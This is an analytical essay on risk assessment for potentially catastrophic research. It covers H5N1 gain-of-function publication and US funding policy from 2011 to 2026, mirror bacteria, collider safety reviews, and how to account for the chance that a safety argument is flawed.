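In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse, received two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and officials asked it only for a recommendation.

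By then both teams had finished their NIH-funded experiments, so it was too late for the government to decide whether the viruses should be created. It could only give advice about the papers describing the work.

In December the board unanimously advised the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly worried about misuse, and less about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the experiments. The board's stated reason was that the harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits", but it had no agreed figure for either.

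Experts disagreed about how deadly the natural H5N1 virus was. By January 2012 there were 577 confirmed human cases and 340 deaths, a fatality rate of 59%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the dispute over that rate. The virologist Peter Palese thought it too high because the count missed people with mild or unnoticed infections. If ten people had caught the virus for every confirmed case, with no further deaths, the rate would be about 6%. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80%. The estimates differed this much even though the natural virus had been infecting people for years, and nobody could ethically find out how the altered viruses would behave in humans.

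The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision, as recorded in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It had heard from more influenza specialists and seen unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to a statement reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Officials had also been unable to find a workable way to give the full details only to people who needed them, as the December compromise required.

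Some of the evidence had changed, which was a good reason for the board to revise its advice, but the board also seems to have changed its test. In December it asked whether the harm outweighed the benefits. In March it stressed that the papers did not appear to contain information that would "immediately enable misuse", a phrase quoted by KFF. Someone could answer those two questions differently without learning anything new. Osterholm, who sat on the board and voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got.

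Both papers appeared that year. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the day before the board announced its reversal, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy at least let officials raise the question while a project was still under way.

### Two estimates of the same accident

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories admitted mishandling anthrax and H5N1 samples, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily while it had the risks and benefits assessed.

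Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published an estimate that December in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from the accident record. US laboratories working with dangerous agents at the second-highest level of containment had reported four staff infections in just under 2,044 laboratory-years, which is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Epidemic models suggested that one worker infected with a transmissible new flu would start widespread transmission with a probability of 5 to 60%. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic:

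$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \qquad\qquad 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0012$$

or between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%. Lipsitch and Inglesby then allowed for a fatality rate anywhere from 1 to 60%, and arrived at an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year of work. Nearly all of that 700-fold range comes from two inputs, the chance of spread and the fatality rate, and experts had already failed to agree on the fatality rate of the natural virus.

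Fouchier replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that general statistics were a poor guide to his own laboratory. None of the four infections involved a virus, and his team worked in a specially built facility with extra barriers, vaccines, antiviral drugs and a plan for isolating anyone exposed. Allowing for all this, he calculated that an accident of the kind Lipsitch and Inglesby feared would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Their figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 years, which is at least three million times as often.

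The choice of accident record explains little of this. If Fouchier was right to leave out bacterial and fungal infections, the record shows no infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. By the same $e^{-\varphi T}$ formula as for a reactor's uneventful record, the chance of seeing no infections stays above 5% for any yearly rate up to about 0.15%. So even with Fouchier's exclusions, the record does not rule out a rate only slightly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Many of those laboratories also never handled viruses, so the absence of viral infections is weaker evidence of a low rate.

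Almost all of the difference comes from how much credit to give precautions. If each one cuts the risk tenfold and they fail independently, seven of them cut it ten-million-fold. But precautions often fail together. For example, a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take antiviral drugs or go into isolation. Nobody had measured how often this happens in laboratories like Fouchier's.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also made a large assumption, that a virus able to spread between ferrets would spread between people as easily as pandemic flu. If that is wrong, their estimate is much too high, so I would trust it more as a warning than as a measurement. Fouchier was probably also right that his laboratory was safer than average. But no available evidence could justify a figure in the billions of years, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby had at least started by counting real infections.

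### Gryphon's comparison

The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to conduct the formal assessment. In its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents quantitatively. It treated theft, sabotage and deliberate attack semi-quantitatively, scoring and ranking scenarios where it had no basis for a probability. It assessed the benefits mostly in words.

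Gryphon's way round the missing accident data was to compare each altered strain with its natural form. In simplified notation, let $p$ be the chance that a virus escapes from a laboratory in a year, $s$ the chance that an escape sets off a pandemic, and $d$ the number of deaths that would follow. The risk from the altered strain (subscript $a$), divided by the risk from the natural one (subscript $n$), is

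$$\frac{p \, s_a \, d_a}{p \, s_n \, d_n} = \frac{s_a \, d_a}{s_n \, d_n}$$

The escape rate $p$, which nobody knew, cancels out when the altered strain's risk is divided by the original's. If an alteration doubles the chance that an escape causes a pandemic and triples the deaths, the risk is six times as high, whether laboratories have an accident every year or every thousand years. This works only if the two strains are equally likely to escape, which is reasonable when the same people handle them in the same rooms.

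The analysts still had to fill in a good deal from judgment:

| Part of the analysis | Mainly data | Mainly judgment or borrowed figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Past epidemics and the behaviour of natural strains | Human error rates taken from other industries, and the behaviour of strains that nobody had made |
| Deliberate misuse | Past thefts, attacks and sabotage | Who might try in future, and what they would be able to do |
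| Benefits | Published research and current public health practice | Whether the work would lead to better vaccines or surveillance, and whether safer methods would do as well |

Gryphon concluded that much gain-of-function research would add little to the risk of working with the natural viruses, but that a few alterations could add a lot. It also found that some of the work had benefits, including for vaccine production, that would be hard to get by other methods.

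The National Academies held symposia before and after Gryphon's analysis. At the first, in December 2014, Charles Haas made his complaint about exposure and dose. At the second, in March 2016, participants questioned the analysis's reliance on relative risk. A strain ten times as dangerous as its natural form might be acceptable if the natural virus would cause a laboratory pandemic once in ten million years, but hardly if it would do so once in a thousand. The escape rate cancels out when the strains are compared, but people need it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

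Participants also worried about the borrowed error rates, since a technician in protective clothing may make mistakes at a different rate from a control-room operator. Gryphon measured risks in numbers but described benefits in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. That was a fair complaint about its usefulness, though inventing a number for the value of future knowledge would only have hidden the problem.

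The NSABB used the analysis in its recommendations that May. It advised that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, and accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks. Gryphon's comparison supported limiting extra oversight to a small subset fairly well, but it could not be used to determine which of those studies were worth the risk, so the board proposed that officials decide case by case.

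### Weighing each case

The White House set out that approach in January 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause in December, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version. Funding agencies would refer a proposal to an HHS panel if they could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

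In its first five years the panel saw only a handful of proposals. That could mean that very little research was dangerous, or that agencies were not referring the dangerous research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2023 that HHS had given no standard for what counted as "reasonably anticipated". An agency therefore had to make a difficult forecast about an experiment before referring it to the panel, which had been set up to make such forecasts.

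Some people suspected that the virus behind Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. The pandemic also exposed a weakness in the definition, because a virus with a low fatality rate had killed millions of people by infecting so many. In 2022, government advisers therefore proposed reviewing research on a wider range of pathogens (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

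The White House adopted a broader policy in May 2024, due to start a year later. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects. The universities' association COGR warned that the policy would add substantial burdens because researchers and institutions would have to screen many more agents and types of experiment.

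No one found out how well the 2024 policy worked, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy. In June, NIH told grant holders to look for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in their own projects. According to the notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end funding for such work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in force.

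In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Officials had little time and a short definition, which they appear to have applied to almost anything it could cover.

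### Prohibiting a category

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To count as such, a project must both seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or recreating an extinct one, and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle.

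The policy has a separate route for uncertain cases, which it calls potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The lead researcher declares in writing whether a project might qualify. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. They prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk if an agency is interested in funding the project. A single independent third party reviews both and should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency may fund the work only after this review, which is meant to ensure that the project falls outside the prohibited class.

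The plan has to change the experiment so that no prohibited research takes place. The policy explicitly distinguishes this from a plan for doing such research safely. This breaks sharply with Asilomar, where biologists allowed riskier experiments behind stronger barriers. A laboratory can no longer qualify for federal money to do prohibited work by strengthening its containment.

There is a good argument for a ban when the data are this poor. Case-by-case weighing requires estimating the risk, and Fouchier and Lipsitch had shown that qualified people could disagree by a factor of millions. Researchers also have an interest in the lower estimate. A funder that refuses a whole category does not have to settle that disagreement for each project. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, welcomed the first explicit prohibition in Bhattacharya (2026), *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping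 High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and said it came with stronger enforcement and transparency. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the change as a simplification that replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard.

Critics doubt that the standard is clear. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for over a decade, said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks.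 Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The critics have a point about the wording, because someone still has to decide whether a risk is "substantial", and that takes the same missing information as before. The policy defines potential by whether relevant experts would expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely, without giving a number for either. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Much of the weighing therefore now takes place when people decide whether a project belongs in the category.

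The penalties will affect those decisions. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose current funding and face up to five years without federal money for life sciences. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not a concern. A cautious researcher will probably report more projects than necessary, or avoid the field. Supporters may want that for the most dangerous experiments, but the value of useful research that nobody proposes is as hard to measure as the risk of an accident.

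The new body should at least be more visible than the HHS panel. The policy requires it to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. It will include government officials as well as outside specialists, so "third-party" mainly means separate from the agency that wants to fund the project.

Implementation is behind schedule. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage gives them 180 days for implementation guidance, which would be mid-January 2027. No announcement of the body had appeared by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal research rules with entries up to 16 November, shows no NIH guidance under the policy. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*,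 projects flagged in 2025 stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Some researchers have therefore waited more than sixteen months for a body that can assess whether their work is dangerous.

The ban also applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must look for dangerous work they fund in other ways and report it annually, but a private company with no federal grants can continue such work. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take legislation.

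### Mirror life

The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth consistently uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA, and a mirror organism would do the reverse. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a living mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away but might be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and might largely fail to respond to reversed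 ones. The viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria.

None of the usual reassurances applied to mirror bacteria. As far as anyone knows, they have never existed in nature, so there was no natural evidence of safety like that from cosmic rays hitting the Moon. Proceeding in small steps would not help much if a single escaped cell could multiply. The 38 looked for a limit that would reliably stop mirror bacteria, such as a shortage of food they could use, and did not find one they trusted. They also doubted that containment could be made reliable enough. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and funders should not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

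Their argument rests on well-established biology, but it extrapolates from isolated molecules and ordinary microbes to a whole organism that nobody has observed. Some biologists replied that the threat was too remote to justify restrictions. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared a ban to stopping the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others worried that restrictions would hinder research on mirror-image molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 had tried to address that concern by exempting such molecules, since a molecule cannot reproduce. The exemption does not settle how close to a complete cell researchers should be allowed to go.

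Ellington's comparison understates the difference between the two harms. People could respond to cybercrime as it appeared, whereas a self-reproducing organism might be impossible to recall. Waiting also sacrifices little while no one can build a mirror cell and few careers or companies depend on the work. But the 38 asked for evidence of safety that may be hard to obtain without making the organism. Tests on non-living mirror molecules could show whether immune systems respond to them, but not how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in soil or in a person.

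The 2026 policy covers all this in a footnote, which appears twice and counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent. The footnote does not discuss the evidence. Its wording is odd because the other prohibited outcomes mostly concern changes to an agent that already exists, but it means the review body does not have to estimate the risk of an organism nobody has seen. The footnote applies only to federally funded work, and the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

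## What if the safety argument itself is wrong?

Physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders had natural evidence of the kind that was missing for mirror bacteria. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. The reviewers used this record to argue for the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. They published their arguments and critics published objections, so anyone can see which premises failed and how much that mattered.

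### Three feared disasters

RHIC smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Another fear was vacuum decay, in which a collision would shift empty space into a more stable state that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. The third was a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that would turn ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact until it had converted the whole planet.

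In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. They estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most one part in $10^{22}$ as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole. For a dangerous strangelet to form, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, and a collision would have to produce one. The strangelet would also need a negative charge, because positively charged nuclei would repel a positive one. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

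Theory could not rule out vacuum decay so firmly, so for that they counted. About $10^{47}$ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would produce about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in its lifetime. Since none of the natural ones had destroyed space, the reviewers put the chance that RHIC would at no more than

$$\frac{2\times10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2\times10^{-36}$$

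The safety argument for strangelets relied on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in the Moon's surface about $10^{28}$ times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes flies on at nearly the speed of light, and a fast strangelet would probably break up in its next collision. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. The physicists therefore looked at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and blow them up. Astronomers see no more than about five exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which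 limits the chance of a strangelet to $10^{-19}$ per collision. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is at most two in a billion per year of running.

Jaffe and colleagues noted a gap in this argument too: a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still last long enough to do damage on Earth. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed out further ways around the bounds, though he said none of them weakened the theoretical case. The reviewers answered that someone willing to assume strange enough physics can escape any bound. That is true, but physicists also needed theory to decide whether a collision on the Moon was enough like one at Brookhaven for the bound to apply.

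### How small is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) complained that physicists had treated weak bounds on the risk from RHIC as strong reassurance. He did not think that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. A bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high, which is why Kent used the bound to calculate his figure of 120 expected deaths.

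Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound does not show this. If the risk were two in a billion per year, as their bound allows, the chance of at least one disaster in that time would be about 63%.

The laboratory's reviewers made a related slip when they first described their bounds as comfortable, and Kent later guessed how. On the most cautious assumptions in their first version, if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. If the chance of a disaster at RHIC is $p$, the chance that the Moon would have survived is then

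$$e^{-10{,}000\,p}$$

When $p$ is 1, the probability that the Moon would have survived is so small that its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. When $p$ is one in 10,000, that probability is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000, which would be intolerable when everyone's life is at stake.

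Kent based his own limit on a rule from Britain's radiation protection board, which wanted the yearly risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths as typical and scaled the limit to a world population of six billion, which gave about $10^{-15}$ per year. To include future people, he assumed ten billion people at a time, living 100 years each, for another billion years. That is $10^{17}$ lives, ten million times as many as are at stake today, which lowered the limit to $10^{-22}$ per year.

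Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid. Kent put the natural risk at roughly one in a billion per year. He objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The bound of two in a billion per year would also narrowly fail the test.

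Kent accepted that benefits should count, and that a discovery might one day save many lives. His specific limit of $10^{-22}$ is hard to defend because it rests on a billion-year forecast, but his objection to the 120 expected deaths does not depend on that limit.

### The evidence of survivors

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised a different problem, which is that a long quiet past gives little evidence about the danger, because nobody can observe their own extinction. Even if disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any people who existed would find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to natural disasters in general and concludes that survivors tend to underestimate the risk.

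How much this selection effect matters depends on which object's survival is used as evidence. It matters most for the bound of $2\times10^{-36}$ on vacuum decay, because a single natural decay within range would have left no one to record it. The Moon's survival is better evidence, unless its destruction would also have sterilised the Earth. The survival of distant stars is better still, since people on Earth could have seen them explode and lived.

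Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, which suggests that black holes and strangelets rarely destroy planets. For vacuum decay, which gives no warning, they used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were often being destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen no more than once in a billion years. They added that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so the yearly risk from a collider was at most $10^{-12}$.

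Kent disagreed again, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. The calculation assumes that a disaster can prevent a planet from forming as well as destroy an existing one, but an asteroid or a strangelet cannot prevent a planet from forming. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence about the risk of such disasters. This criticism mostly does not apply to vacuum decay, which would both prevent and destroy planets. Kent's other criticism affects the final figure more. On the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, natural disasters might be only ten times as common as artificial ones, not 1,000 times.

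RHIC had been running for five years by the time Tegmark and Bostrom published. Specialists had read the review closely and argued over it, but no one had corrected the survival bias.

### Black holes and dense stars

In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make tiny black holes evaporate almost instantly. Nobody had ever observed it, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned another study.

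Johnson, a law professor, suspects that CERN was looking for arguments to support a conclusion it had already reached. The same history is also consistent with reviewers replacing a premise that had become doubtful, as they should. Either way, the confident statement of 1999 lasted about two years.

In the official LHC review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) again began with cosmic rays. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The argument's weak point was the difference in speed, as it had been with the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move extremely fast. The Earth or the Sun would stop it if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one would pass straight through. Black holes from the LHC would be slower, and a few might stay in the Earth.

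Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, stellar remnants dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. They assumed, contrary to accepted theory, that black holes do not evaporate. How fast a black hole would grow then depends on the distance over which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth came to harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the Earth would be in danger and white dwarfs would still survive.

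This was both a bounding argument and a natural-experiment argument. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They also assumed, against growing evidence, that cosmic rays consist mostly of heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes.

Giddings and Mangano's safety argument did not end the dispute. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Plaga accepted their calculations but started from different assumptions. He described black holes that would give off dangerous radiation on Earth but leave no visible trace in the stars. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), though according to Johnson they answered only some of his points. Their safety argument also applies to one machine at a time. *Possibility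 of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) considers a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and finds that the comparison with stars changes considerably.

Neither collider has done any harm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the fastest kinds of disaster would have left nobody to report them. RHIC produced better evidence by testing some of the reviewers' assumptions. It collided copper nuclei, which are similar to the iron nuclei on the Moon, and they behaved much like gold nuclei. The collisions were also so hot that Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in one to making an ice cube in a furnace. These results strengthened the 1999 review, but physicists had to run the collider to get them.

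### A formula for argument error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson from these disputes. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has given the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the chance of disaster whether or not it is sound:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

Here $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound. The expert reports $P(X\mid A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. $P(X\mid \neg A)$ is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. $P(A)$ is the chance that the argument is sound, and $P(\neg A)$ is the chance that it is flawed.

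To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a report gives a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999\times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Calling the disaster impossible sets $P(X\mid A)$ to zero but barely changes the total risk. That is why Bethe could be certain about the atmosphere and LA-602 could still reasonably end with a call for more work. The possibility of a flaw also makes extremely small probabilities almost meaningless, because nobody can be sure enough of the reasoning behind them. For example, Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk, gave odds below $10^{-40}$ that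 a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. A calculated risk of 10% would stay at about 10%.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

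These figures show that a one-in-a-billion chance of error is not believable, but they are only a rough guide to error rates in physics. Most come from medicine, and few rounding errors would reverse a paper's conclusion. A safety argument with a margin of many powers of ten can still hold despite an error that would make a prescription unsafe. On the other hand, journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed, so retraction counts miss undetected errors.

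An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built on that theory or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists of his day did not know about radioactivity, which helps keep the Earth hot. The Castle Bravo designers understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because two teams used different units. Longer arguments have more room for such mistakes. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong, which is far larger than the risk the paper reported.

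### The number nobody knows

The obvious reply is that $P(X\mid \neg A)$ is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC. The guess controls the answer, as the same invented example shows when only that number changes:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in 10 | One in 10,000 |
| One in 1,000 | One in a million |
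| One in a million | Two in a billion |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If an engineer makes a mistake while checking a sound bridge, the bridge stays up. So if a safety argument is flawed, the estimated chance of disaster depends on what people would believe about the danger without that argument. For the colliders, people would still know that each disaster required several unlikely things to be true, though part of that knowledge comes from the theory in doubt.

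Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the supposition that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without a further argument, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word. A physicist might reasonably answer that 0.15% is a high probability for the end of the world by a mechanism with no evidence behind it. The formula isolates the disputed quantity, the chance of disaster given a flaw, but cannot supply its value.

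Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They acknowledge that *Probing the Improbable* might also be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should simply accept reported risks, the remaining 10% would raise the risk in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

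The worry about tiny probabilities matters less when nobody claims that the risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where many of the stated probabilities of disaster are large.

### When two arguments share a mistake

Another argument can reduce the chance that the conclusion has no sound support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both, that chance is about 100 times as high. A third argument with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

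Kent noticed this problem in the safety argument for RHIC. The cosmic-ray evidence depended on theory, because physicists had used theory to work out how a strangelet would travel and break up on the Moon. If they were badly wrong about strange matter, they might also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the Moon's survival. This weakens the claim that theory and the cosmic-ray record were enough together, even if neither was enough alone.

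Dependence between arguments can also strengthen a safety case. Black holes are harmless if they evaporate. If they do not, they probably keep their electric charge, because the quantum effect that would remove it closely resembles the one that makes them evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have left charged black holes inside the Earth and the Sun, whose survival suggests that such black holes are harmless. So if the evaporation argument failed, the charge argument would become stronger. The white-dwarf argument covers the unlikely case that black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate. Ord and colleagues praised this structure, though they wanted more review.

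Engineers face the same problem when they write a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, each of which supports the claim by itself, from complementary ones, which cover only part of it. Confusing them gives odd results, as with a scoring method described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that treats every claim as independent and necessary, so a more thorough case tends to get a lower score. The paper suggests giving extra credit to two lines of evidence if they depend on sufficiently different mechanisms. Deciding what counts as sufficiently different takes judgment, and according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a common notation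 for such arguments still has no formal way to handle dependence between the supports for a claim.

People can share mistakes too. Four of the five members of the LHC's official review group worked in CERN's theory division. One of them was Mangano, and the group relied heavily on the paper he had written with Giddings, so its review was not an independent check on that paper. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

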